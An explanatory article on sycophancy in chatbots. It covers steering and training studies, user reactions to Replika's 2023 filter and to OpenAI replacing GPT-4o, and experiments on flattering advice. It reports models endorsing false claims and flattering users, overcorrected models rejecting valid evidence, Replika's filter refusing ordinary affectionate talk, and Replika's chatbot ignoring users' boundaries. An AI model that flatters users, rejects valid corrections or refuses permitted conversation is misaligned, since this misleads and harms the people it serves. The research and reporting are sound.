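The harshness may also depend on the model. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a partial replication on two models with downloadable weights, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. A language model judged separately whether each reply endorsed a dubious claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh. Turning up a blend of "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Turning it down far enough made Qwen harsher, but Gemma was not harsh at any setting.

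The same experiment tested whether a tendency to please people might be the real cause. Turning up a direction for people-pleasing and approval-seeking raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma. But this direction overlapped heavily with positive emotion. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen. The experimenters therefore subtracted the shared part:

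remainder = pleasing − (pleasing · positive) × positive

Here both directions have length 1, so their dot product is their cosine similarity. Steering with the remainder no longer increased sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. *The Geometry of Yes* presents this as a possible way to reduce sycophancy without making a model harsh. But in Qwen, sycophancy fell only to about 18%, barely below its starting point. The stronger finding is that the people-pleasing direction increased sycophancy mainly through the part it shared with positive emotion.

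### Separate directions for praise and agreement

Praise and agreement seem easier to separate than affection and agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*: praising the user, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. They used arithmetic and simple facts the models demonstrably knew, and varied independently whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a reply can call the user brilliant and still give the right answer, or accept the wrong answer without praise.

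In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, even though the replies can look the same. Praise had its own direction throughout the layers.

The researchers then steered each behaviour and measured the effect on the other two. The table gives average changes across the model's layers, in percentage points.

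| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

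A company could therefore train its chatbot to stop gushing, and it might still endorse false beliefs as often as before. But steering was both effective and selective in only 11–63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour. The examples of praise were also artificial, such as compliments added to sums.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test affection or emotional validation. Also, a direction computed from a mixture of behaviours can shift all of them together, which is how they explain why *Persona vectors* and similar work could steer sycophancy as if it were one trait.

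It can also matter whether a user is wrong about a fact or merely has a strong opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared a model's internal direction for giving in on a false claim with its direction for dropping neutrality and adopting the user's opinion. The two directions were very similar in Gemma 3 12B (a cosine similarity of 0.84) but almost unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). In Llama, using separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% before the replies became unusable, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. Much of what people tell a companion chatbot is opinion, so a remedy tested only on facts might work in one model and fail in another.

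Steering against a poorly chosen direction can also suppress agreement when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction intended to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model was sycophantic 93% of the time with a casual prompt but only 5% of the time with a neutral one. Steering against the direction did more damage with the neutral prompt, where sycophancy was already rare. It reduced correct agreement on factual questions by 30%, compared with 3% for the casual prompt.

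### Anti-sycophancy training that overshoots

A model that learns to stand its ground may also start to reject valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this with conversations of two turns. The model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user objects without giving any evidence. If it is wrong, the model receives a note with supporting evidence. This gives two rates:

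yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / all right first answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Two of the four small models tested began with yielding rates above 70%. The researchers used preference training to teach each model to keep right answers under pressure. They also trained separate copies on a mixture of those examples and examples of accepting evidence. These are the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

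| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Resisting pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact-checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic | Resisting pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Arithmetic | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |
| Lesser-known people and things | Resisting pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Lesser-known people and things | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On fact-checking, the one-sided training made the model much more stubborn, while the mixture avoided this and kept most of the benefit. On arithmetic, the mixture made the model yield more often than before. On questions about lesser-known people and things, even the one-sided training improved both rates. So the trade-off is common but not universal, and better examples help only some of the time. Another model, Qwen3-8B, yielded more often on all four sets of questions after it was trained to resist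 pressure.

The effect of the one-sided training also depended on how the evidence was worded. It reduced Llama's updating by 18.3 points when an explanation of an arithmetic problem came as a reference note, and by 53.2 points when the same explanation began with "I think", as if it were the user's own view. People talking to a companion chatbot rarely attach reference notes, so a model with this fault would fail to update on most of the good reasons they give.

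*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measures overcorrection with 1,000 questions the model had answered incorrectly. The user tentatively suggests the right answer, and the score is how often the model accepts it. The table shows this score for Qwen2.5-7B alongside the model's accuracy on questions where the user's message was misleading.

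| Method | Accuracy despite a misleading user | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| SMART, the paper's own method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Training on disagreement made the model somewhat harder to mislead, but it then rejected more than half of the valid corrections. A Mistral model trained the same way rejected nearly three-quarters. SMART did better on both measures. It searches through many lines of reasoning, then rewards both the right answer and the steps that reduce uncertainty about it. When it wasn't misled, the model scored 56.7% on the same questions, so 50.3% is close to what it could have achieved. But these models are small and old, and SMART needs questions with a known answer.

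Newer and larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how often models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own. When the user suggested the answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct for half of the questions, so Opus's apparent resistance to sycophancy was partly a reluctance to accept correct information.

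The same team found that hidden instructions against deferring to users also made models less likely to accept credible sources, although the instructions did not mention sources. Across models and instructions, the drop in deference was closely correlated with the drop in acceptance of sources (0.87 for the four frontier models, where 1 would be a perfect match). In models with downloadable weights, the researchers disabled a tiny set of internal numbers that supported sycophancy, and the models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, so the two behaviors evidently share some machinery. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference to how often it deferred. The deference may therefore come from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than from an attempt to please in the moment.

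Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction reduced sycophancy in some models, including Claude Sonnet and Opus, but increased it in others. The instruction demanded a one-word answer, which may have contributed. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting real mistakes behave like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A companion app that keeps replies short to resemble text messages could lose this benefit unless the model reasons out of the user's sight before replying.

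A test that only counts agreement would score a stubborn model as an improvement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards the user, and its quality suffers because of the shift. Sympathy alone does not meet the third condition. Most of the overcorrection tests do not measure tone. A model can reject a valid correction politely, so these results are better evidence of needless disagreement than of the coldness users complain about in less flattering chatbots.

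### How much of the trade-off comes from the training data

The experiments give some reason to think that models link warmth with agreement by default. Warmth training increased errors in all five models in the Oxford study, and turning up positive emotions increased sycophancy in Claude, Qwen and Gemma. The most likely source is human writing, where people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that the emotion directions come largely from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses mostly human-written text. Ratings that favour kind replies over correct ones could then strengthen the link.

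But this pattern is a default rather than a necessity, so it should be easier to change. The unsteered reply about the paintings was polite and honest, Gemma did not become harsh when its positive emotions were turned down, and Llama could learn to resist pressure on fact-checking questions without losing its ability to accept evidence. The last result is the most useful to a company because it required changing only the mix of training examples. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a similar precaution, pairing each trivia question in its training set with one user who has the wrong answer, whom the model should correct, and one who has the right answer, whom it should agree with. Without the users who are right, the model could score well by always disagreeing.

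A comparable remedy for warmth would be to train models on kind corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replies from skilled therapists as one source. Their experiment could add a third group of models, trained on equally warm replies that often tell users they are mistaken. If those models scored as high on warmth as the existing warm models but made no more errors than the original models, most of the trade-off would have come from the examples used to train the existing warm models. If the errors remained, the link between warmth and errors would have been in the model before the warmth training, and Anthropic's suggestion of choosing pretraining text that shows warmth with appropriate boundaries would look more promising.

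Choosing good training examples takes more than removing the flattering ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines preference training in which other models write the replies. The trained model's sycophancy closely followed the relative sycophancy of those models, even though no single example contained sycophantic agreement. The signal was spread across so many examples that filtering could not remove it without discarding a large part of the data. A company that uses a flattering model to write examples of kind corrections might therefore make its own chatbot more flattering, even if each correction looks honest.

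Released models such as GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Haiku 4.5 are weak evidence either way, since companies change many things between versions. A more informative model card would report warmth, praise, agreement with false claims, acceptance of valid corrections and harshness separately, both for users who sound sad and for users who sound neutral. A company could then see whether a new version had become more honest or only less pleasant.

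## How users responded when Replika and ChatGPT changed

Companies rarely publish separate scores for warmth, praise and agreement, so most of the evidence that chatbots turn cold after an update comes from people who were using them at the time. Two updates set off especially large reactions. In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play, and in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users treated as a friend or partner, with GPT-5. After both updates, people on Reddit mourned a companion who was "gone". These similar reactions may describe quite different changes in the software, because Replika had blocked one kind of conversation while OpenAI had swapped the whole model.

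### Replika in February 2023

Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, originally wanted to bring back to life a friend she had lost, according to Tong's March 2023 Reuters article, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* In the early years the company scripted most of the emotional dialogue. Later a language model generated 80–90% of it, and some users began romantic relationships with the chatbot. *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, from The Decoder, reports that the company considered limiting romantic conversations in about 2018 but decided against it because users said they helped with loneliness and sadness.

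Of Replika's 2 million users, 250,000 were paying subscribers, who could make the companion their romantic partner for $69.99 a year. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, told Tong that Replika had put more emphasis on sexual role-play after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured people with promises of sex.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, so it could not keep children out of sexual conversations. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, report that the company had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play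 worldwide, including for adult subscribers.

De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order, which is the natural reading of the dates. Kuyda denied this and said the new filters had been in development long before the order. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company already developing a filter might release it earlier and less finished once a regulator threatens a fine.

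The new replies were short and similar. When a user made a sexual advance, the companion answered "let's change the subject" or "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." The filter in the ship's captain example works differently, because the service generates a new reply whenever it blocks one. If the service substitutes a stock phrase instead, the user gets a refusal from a character that had played along the day before, and milder affection does not become more common.

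Kuyda said she meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", after the American film rating that allows romance and implied sex but not explicit sex scenes. That standard should have allowed endearments and hugs. But according to users cited by The Decoder, the filter sometimes reacted to non-erotic talk about the relationship. If they were right, this was over-refusal, and it would help explain why people complained that their companions had turned cold as well as that a feature had gone. There is no published count of how often this happened.

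Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app, told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self". He sometimes caught glimpses of the old Lily Rose before the coldness returned, and he attributed this to changes in the code. De Freitas and colleagues mention that the company may have adjusted its filters several times that month, but a filter that reacts to only some messages would produce the same pattern without further updates.

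A change of model is a less likely explanation. Replika once used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and later moved to its own model, but *I tell him everything that I do* (Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues) dates that move to 2021, so it could hardly have made companions turn cold overnight two years later.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let only users who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version, which included erotic role-play. But in one of the Reddit posts in *Technically Love*, a user complains that a Replika has stopped erotic role-play again, much as it had "a few years ago". In 2025, after a long investigation, Italy fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million, and the app is still banned there.

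### ChatGPT from August 2025

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for flattery in April 2025. The company later said that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to an October 2026 article by Digital Trends.

OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance but did not warn users that the older models would disappear the same day, according to InsideHook's *Inside the Forums for Humans and Their AI "Soulmates"*. In Reddit forums for people with AI partners, users wrote that a "partner" had become a "tool". A participant interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said GPT-5 was horrible and had no compassion or warmth. The same person admitted to being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and saw this as the bigger worry.

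GPT-5 was also harder to get to know than GPT-4o because its replies came from several models. Ingram explains in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that it chose between them based on each question's complexity and topic. A user could therefore get a different manner of reply when asking about grief than when asking about dinner, even if OpenAI changed nothing in between.

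OpenAI soon gave in to users' complaints, and by 25 August it had brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer (IOL, 2025). Replika had also restored its old companion for only some users, but it chose them by when they had joined rather than by whether they paid. The change to GPT-5's tone also makes users' verdicts hard to compare, since people who tried it later in the year were judging a different version from the one that upset users at launch.

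In the autumn, OpenAI also began switching some sensitive conversations to other models, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This is a sensible way to give distressed users more careful replies without changing the model for everyone else. But someone who confides in a companion after a bad day is more likely to trigger the switch than someone who asks for a recipe, so the companion would be most likely to sound unfamiliar when the user most wanted familiarity. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, quotes a user who complained that ChatGPT ignored the model they had picked and used whatever it liked. The quotation doesn't include the topic of the conversation, so the switch may not have been a safety measure.

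Users also reported that a companion's personality drifted while the model version stayed the same. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum with the same name, 22% of discussions about models described such changes. The company might have altered hidden instructions without saying so, or the app might have stored new facts about the user. Chance could also be the cause, because the software draws each reply at random and several dull replies in a row can look like a change in personality.

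In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. An article quoted in Instapundit's *21st CENTURY RELATIONSHIPS* describes hundreds of replies to a woman who was mourning her companion, and a petition with 22,530 signatures to keep the model. One user's companion wrote "I choose you", and her next message produced a model-not-found error. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, six months earlier, which gave these users a warning of sorts, but many were still distraught.

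### Counting the reaction

The best measurement of the two reactions is *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and the three colleagues with whom he wrote the 2024 paper on Replika. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit's Replika and ChatGPT forums from the 30 days before and after each update, as Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes.

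A language model labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative and identified its main emotion. It also noted whether the writer described the AI as lost or changed, mentioned mental health, or wanted the old version back. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). That is fewer than one post in 150, but enough to reveal any mistake the model made often.

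The table combines results reported by Harvard Gazette with effect sizes from El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?*

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Effect size for sadness (d) | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Effect size for signs of poor mental health (d) | 1.72 | 0.63 |
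| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The effect size d expresses a change in units of ordinary variation:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large. The figure of 2.67 probably compares days rather than people, and daily averages vary much less than individuals do, which makes d larger. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes the team's Replika analysis as a comparison of the proportion of negative posts per day. Suppose that 5% of posts were sad on an average day before the update, with a standard deviation of two percentage points (both numbers are invented). A d of 2.67 would then mean a rise to just over 10%, which would be an obvious change in the forum, although about nine posts in ten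 would still not be sad.

Users on the Replika forum were mostly sad, while those on the ChatGPT forum were mostly angry and surprised. Infobae reports that negative posts about Replika stayed above their earlier level on 29 of the 30 days after the change. Negative posts on the ChatGPT forum peaked immediately and fell faster, but they also stayed above their earlier level all month. The Replika figures end in early March, before the company restored the old version, so they do not show whether getting a companion back ended users' grief.

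The researchers link the difference partly to the products, because Replika is sold as a companion and ChatGPT is not. They also note that OpenAI had announced GPT-5, while Replika's users discovered the change for themselves. The second explanation is weaker, because people with companions were mourning the old models, which OpenAI removed without warning.

The make-up of the forums could also account for much of the difference. Nearly everyone on Replika's forum has a companion, while many people on ChatGPT's forum use it for code or homework. If people with companions wrote one in five posts there (an invented share) and reacted as Replika's users did, negative posts across the forum would rise by five percentage points. The actual rise was 13 points, so many other people must have been unhappy too, perhaps for reasons unrelated to attachment. The forum averages therefore can't show which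 company's users were more attached to their chatbots.

### What sentiment on Reddit can show

The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the complaints. Negative posts jumped as soon as each update arrived, and many were explicitly about it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found a similar jump in discussion of model changes when GPT-5 came out, and less talk about users' relationships with their companions.

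It is hard to tell which part of an update people were complaining about. Some Replika users may have been upset by the Italian ban, which came in the same week as the app's update and could have made them fear for its survival. GPT-5 had faults besides its tone. One writer quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of their fiction, and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story when it plainly hadn't. The writer missed useful criticism rather than flattery, but their post would count as negative in the same way as a post about losing a chatbot boyfriend.

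A rise in the share of negative posts also does not mean that the share of unhappy users rose by the same amount. If 130 of every 1,000 posts were negative before Replika's update, and the number of other posts stayed at 870, about 400 extra negative posts would raise the negative share to 38%. Those posts could come from 400 people writing one each or 40 people writing ten each, including newcomers who had read about the update in the news. People who never noticed the change, or were glad of it, had little reason to post.

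The figures on mental health also need careful reading. About 20% of the Replika posts about losing an attachment mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", but that share applies only to posts already selected for describing a loss. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the team's earlier research on the whole forum, where the share of posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, or fewer than seven posts in every thousand. The small share does not make the distress of the people who wrote them less serious, and the forum's moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

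Infobae reports that posts describing the update as the loss of a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely to mention mental health as posts that did not. The researchers see this as a sign of mourning rather than disappointment with a product. But people who were already depressed may have been more likely to experience the update as a loss, and a single post such as "I've lost my best friend and I can't cope" counts as both describing a loss and mentioning mental health. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that the study measured language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are a self-selecting group. He expects the average person to react similarly but less strongly. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from September 2026, notes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

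The *Nature Human Behaviour* paper includes seven surveys of 1,452 people in total. In one, the team tested whether Replika users would grieve for their companion or merely be disappointed, by asking them to imagine losing it, a pet, or a favourite app, car, brand, voice assistant or game character. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that users expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss than by the others. This is better evidence of attachment than the posts, because an annoyed customer would have scored high on disappointment and low on mourning.

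The surveys have limits. The first 101 participants in the 2024 paper came from Replika forums, where the most devoted users gather, and people often mispredict how they will feel after a loss. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships in closeness. So most people who lost GPT-4o probably did not feel about it the way members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI did.

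### Grief without a safety measure

People have also mourned after updates that had nothing to do with safety. In December 2020, an update to Replika wiped what companions had learned about their users, in some cases over months or years, without censoring the companions or making them less flattering. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), which analysed posts from Replika's Reddit forum, found that the community responded with grief rather than treating the loss as an inconvenience. The word "reset" appears 315 times among 866 records about lost continuity.

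Henriksen and colleagues found the same mixture in 111 threads, with 4,401 comments, from Replika's forum. Users felt betrayed or abandoned when the app changed unexpectedly, whether because of a new restriction or a bug. Their grief is evidence that the companion changed, but it is poor evidence of what the company did, because users can grieve when a companion becomes cold, forgets things or stops working properly.

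*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how relationships with chatbots end, including through model updates and safety interventions. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, its central finding is that users' distress depends less on the technical change than on how they interpret it. Many people think of the companion as separate from the company that runs it, so they can believe that it still exists but that the company has trapped or censored it. If the loss seems reversible, they may get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats.

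This could make safety tuning more painful than an equally large change with another cause. Users who blame a filter may think it is hiding the real companion, whereas they could wait for the company to fix a bug. Replika's stock phrases made that easy to believe because they interrupted a character that otherwise stayed much the same. The idea fits Butterworth's glimpses of the old Lily Rose, but testing it would require comparing people's reactions to different kinds of update.

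A study by the universities of Surrey and Cardiff, reported in Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*, combined 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika with a survey of 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Users who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable in the relationship. Users who found their companion warm and caring felt less vulnerable and reported better wellbeing. The study measured these associations at one point in time, so it cannot show what would happen if a company made a companion less warm.

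### Whether the chatbots had really changed

None of these studies measured how the chatbots' replies changed. Replika's stock phrases clearly show that its replies did change, but how much ordinary affection disappeared along with the sexual content is unknown. For ChatGPT, even the direction of the change is disputed.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* is the most direct check on what users said about GPT-4o. Users were calling the newer models "cold" and "soulless", and the paper reports that nobody had published a test of the claim. It describes a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concludes that empathy had not changed. If this is right, users were mistaken about empathy but may have been right about other changes. A reply can recognise a person's feelings and still lack the pet names, enthusiasm and turns of phrase that made a companion recognisable. A user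 who writes that the model has lost its empathy may mean any of these.

OpenAI's figure of a two-thirds reduction in sycophancy suggests that users were right to notice less agreement or praise, but it does not establish that GPT-5 was less caring. Later measurements also focus on safety. According to Digital Trends, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own tests, which simulated long conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86% for an earlier model.

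There were serious reasons to change GPT-4o. The same article, citing the Wall Street Journal, links long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Some of the cases involved other models, and such links do not prove that the chatbot caused a death. Even so, these reports meant that OpenAI could not judge the old model by how much its admirers missed it.

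Researchers still lack a comparison that scores both models' replies to the same messages for warmth as well as agreement. They could take conversations that companion users had saved, have each model write the next reply, and ask the users to identify their companion without knowing which model wrote which reply. This would test whether users could tell the models apart, and the scores would show what they were responding to. The retirement of GPT-4o has made this much harder for outside researchers, who may now have to rely on replies saved beforehand.

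### Replika users who wanted less affection

Some Replika users mourned the loss of sexual role-play, but others had complained of unwanted sexual behaviour from the chatbot. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes how the university's researchers analysed more than 35,000 Google Play Store reviews of Replika and found more than 800 that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour. The behaviour ranged from flirting to sexual advances and unsolicited explicit photos, and it continued after users had repeatedly told the chatbot to stop.

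The 800 reviews make up a little over 2% of the total. This doesn't measure the share of users who had such an experience, because most people never write a review, and those who do may complain about something else. Drexel's summary lists persistent disregard for boundaries users had set at 22%, unwanted requests to exchange photos at 13% and attempts to manipulate users into paying for an upgrade at 11%. These are presumably percentages of the 800 reviews, so about 180 would concern ignored boundaries.

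Some complaints of unwanted advances date from 2017, when Replika first appeared in the store, so the February 2023 filter cannot have created the problem. The researchers also noticed a spike in reports of unsolicited sexual photos after the company introduced photo-sharing for premium accounts in 2023, which was a new feature rather than a restriction.

The chatbot reportedly made advances whatever relationship the user had chosen, including sibling and mentor. Afsaneh Razi, who co-led the research, thinks the company probably trained the model on users' own conversations without screening out harmful ones. Some users would have welcomed the flirting in those conversations, and the model may then have flirted with users who didn't want it. This explanation fits Replika's statement that it trained on users' votes, but Razi's team had only the reviews, not the training data.

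Replika's 2023 decision to filter sexual content looks less strange given its two groups of unhappy users. The filter was a reasonable response to the people in Drexel's reviews, but it took something away from the people on Reddit. A setting that the chatbot followed would have served both groups better. Replika already let users choose between friend, partner, sibling and mentor, but according to the reviews the model did not follow their choice.

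Drexel's data might also have shown whether the filter worked. If complaints about advances fell after February 2023 while complaints about coldness rose, the reviews would be fairly good evidence of overcorrection. Researchers would have to count both kinds of complaint month by month and exclude complaints about the new photo feature. They would also have to allow for publicity, since news reports of harassment might prompt people to review much earlier experiences.

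### Divided opinions of ChatGPT's flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people from July to December 2025, a period that included the launch of GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones.

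These percentages are rough estimates, as Noshin and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from a list that links individual words to emotions. Such a list is unreliable for posts like the one by a user who had switched to Grok, another company's chatbot, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. The post is full of approval, but for a chatbot that doesn't flatter. Most of the discussion also fell under neither heading, so the near-tie does not mean that half of ChatGPT's users like being flattered.

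In the posts the researchers read closely, many people found the praise merely irritating and wanted ChatGPT to answer the question. Others described harm, such as a user whose great faith in a project had come from ChatGPT's encouragement, and who gave the project up after realising that the encouragement meant little. Those who valued the affirmation were often dealing with trauma or low self-esteem, or had few people to turn to. Some credited it with helping them recognise abuse or get through a crisis.

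Users also disagreed about which model flattered them. One person with anxiety wrote that GPT-5 "agrees with everything" and had given them statistics about illnesses without asking why they wanted them, which made their anxiety worse. In the same months, other users were leaving GPT-5 because they found it cold. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can stop using endearments and still go along with whatever a user asks.

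Nearly 8% of the discussion was about users' instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user told it to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, and reported that it did. Another found that starting the instructions with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT something like Amazon's Alexa. Some participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* called their companions "yes men" and said they got constructive criticism only when they explicitly asked for it. Users have to suspect flattery before they try any of this, and the person whose project failed suspected it too late.

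## Why people choose flattering chatbots and what it does to them

Posts on Reddit show that some ChatGPT users are tired of its flattery while others depend on it, but they can't show how the flattery affects either group, because people who seek out praise may already differ from people who find it irritating. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the flattering chatbot, though most have used general assistants with special instructions instead of companion apps. The results suggest that people tend to prefer flattery to criticism, and that flattery can make them surer of themselves and less ready to apologise. It is less settled whether flattery leaves people worse off than they would be with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot at all.

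### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models, all now old, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of 3,027 general requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. Another test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Voters had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about things like deception, illegal acts and self-harm.

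The paper sums this up as models affirming users "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean 49 percentage points. The rates for advice and harmful statements also count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice did so. When models explicitly took a side, they sided with the user nearly nine times in ten.

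Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, when the chatbot approved.

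| | Imagined dilemma, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, varying source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had a firm view of their own quarrels. In an exploratory check of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. People still rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the approving model 8–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

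One of the experiments varied the tone of the reply as well as its verdict, making some replies warm and personal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company that made a sycophantic companion sound less warm might therefore upset its users without improving the advice they get. Telling people that a reply came from a human rather than an AI didn't change its effect on their judgement either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

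The main weakness is that none of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot. If the man who quit his job feels more in the right after hearing "That was brave" than "That was irresponsible", the praise may have made him more sure of himself or the criticism may have made him less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Recognising flattery is not enough

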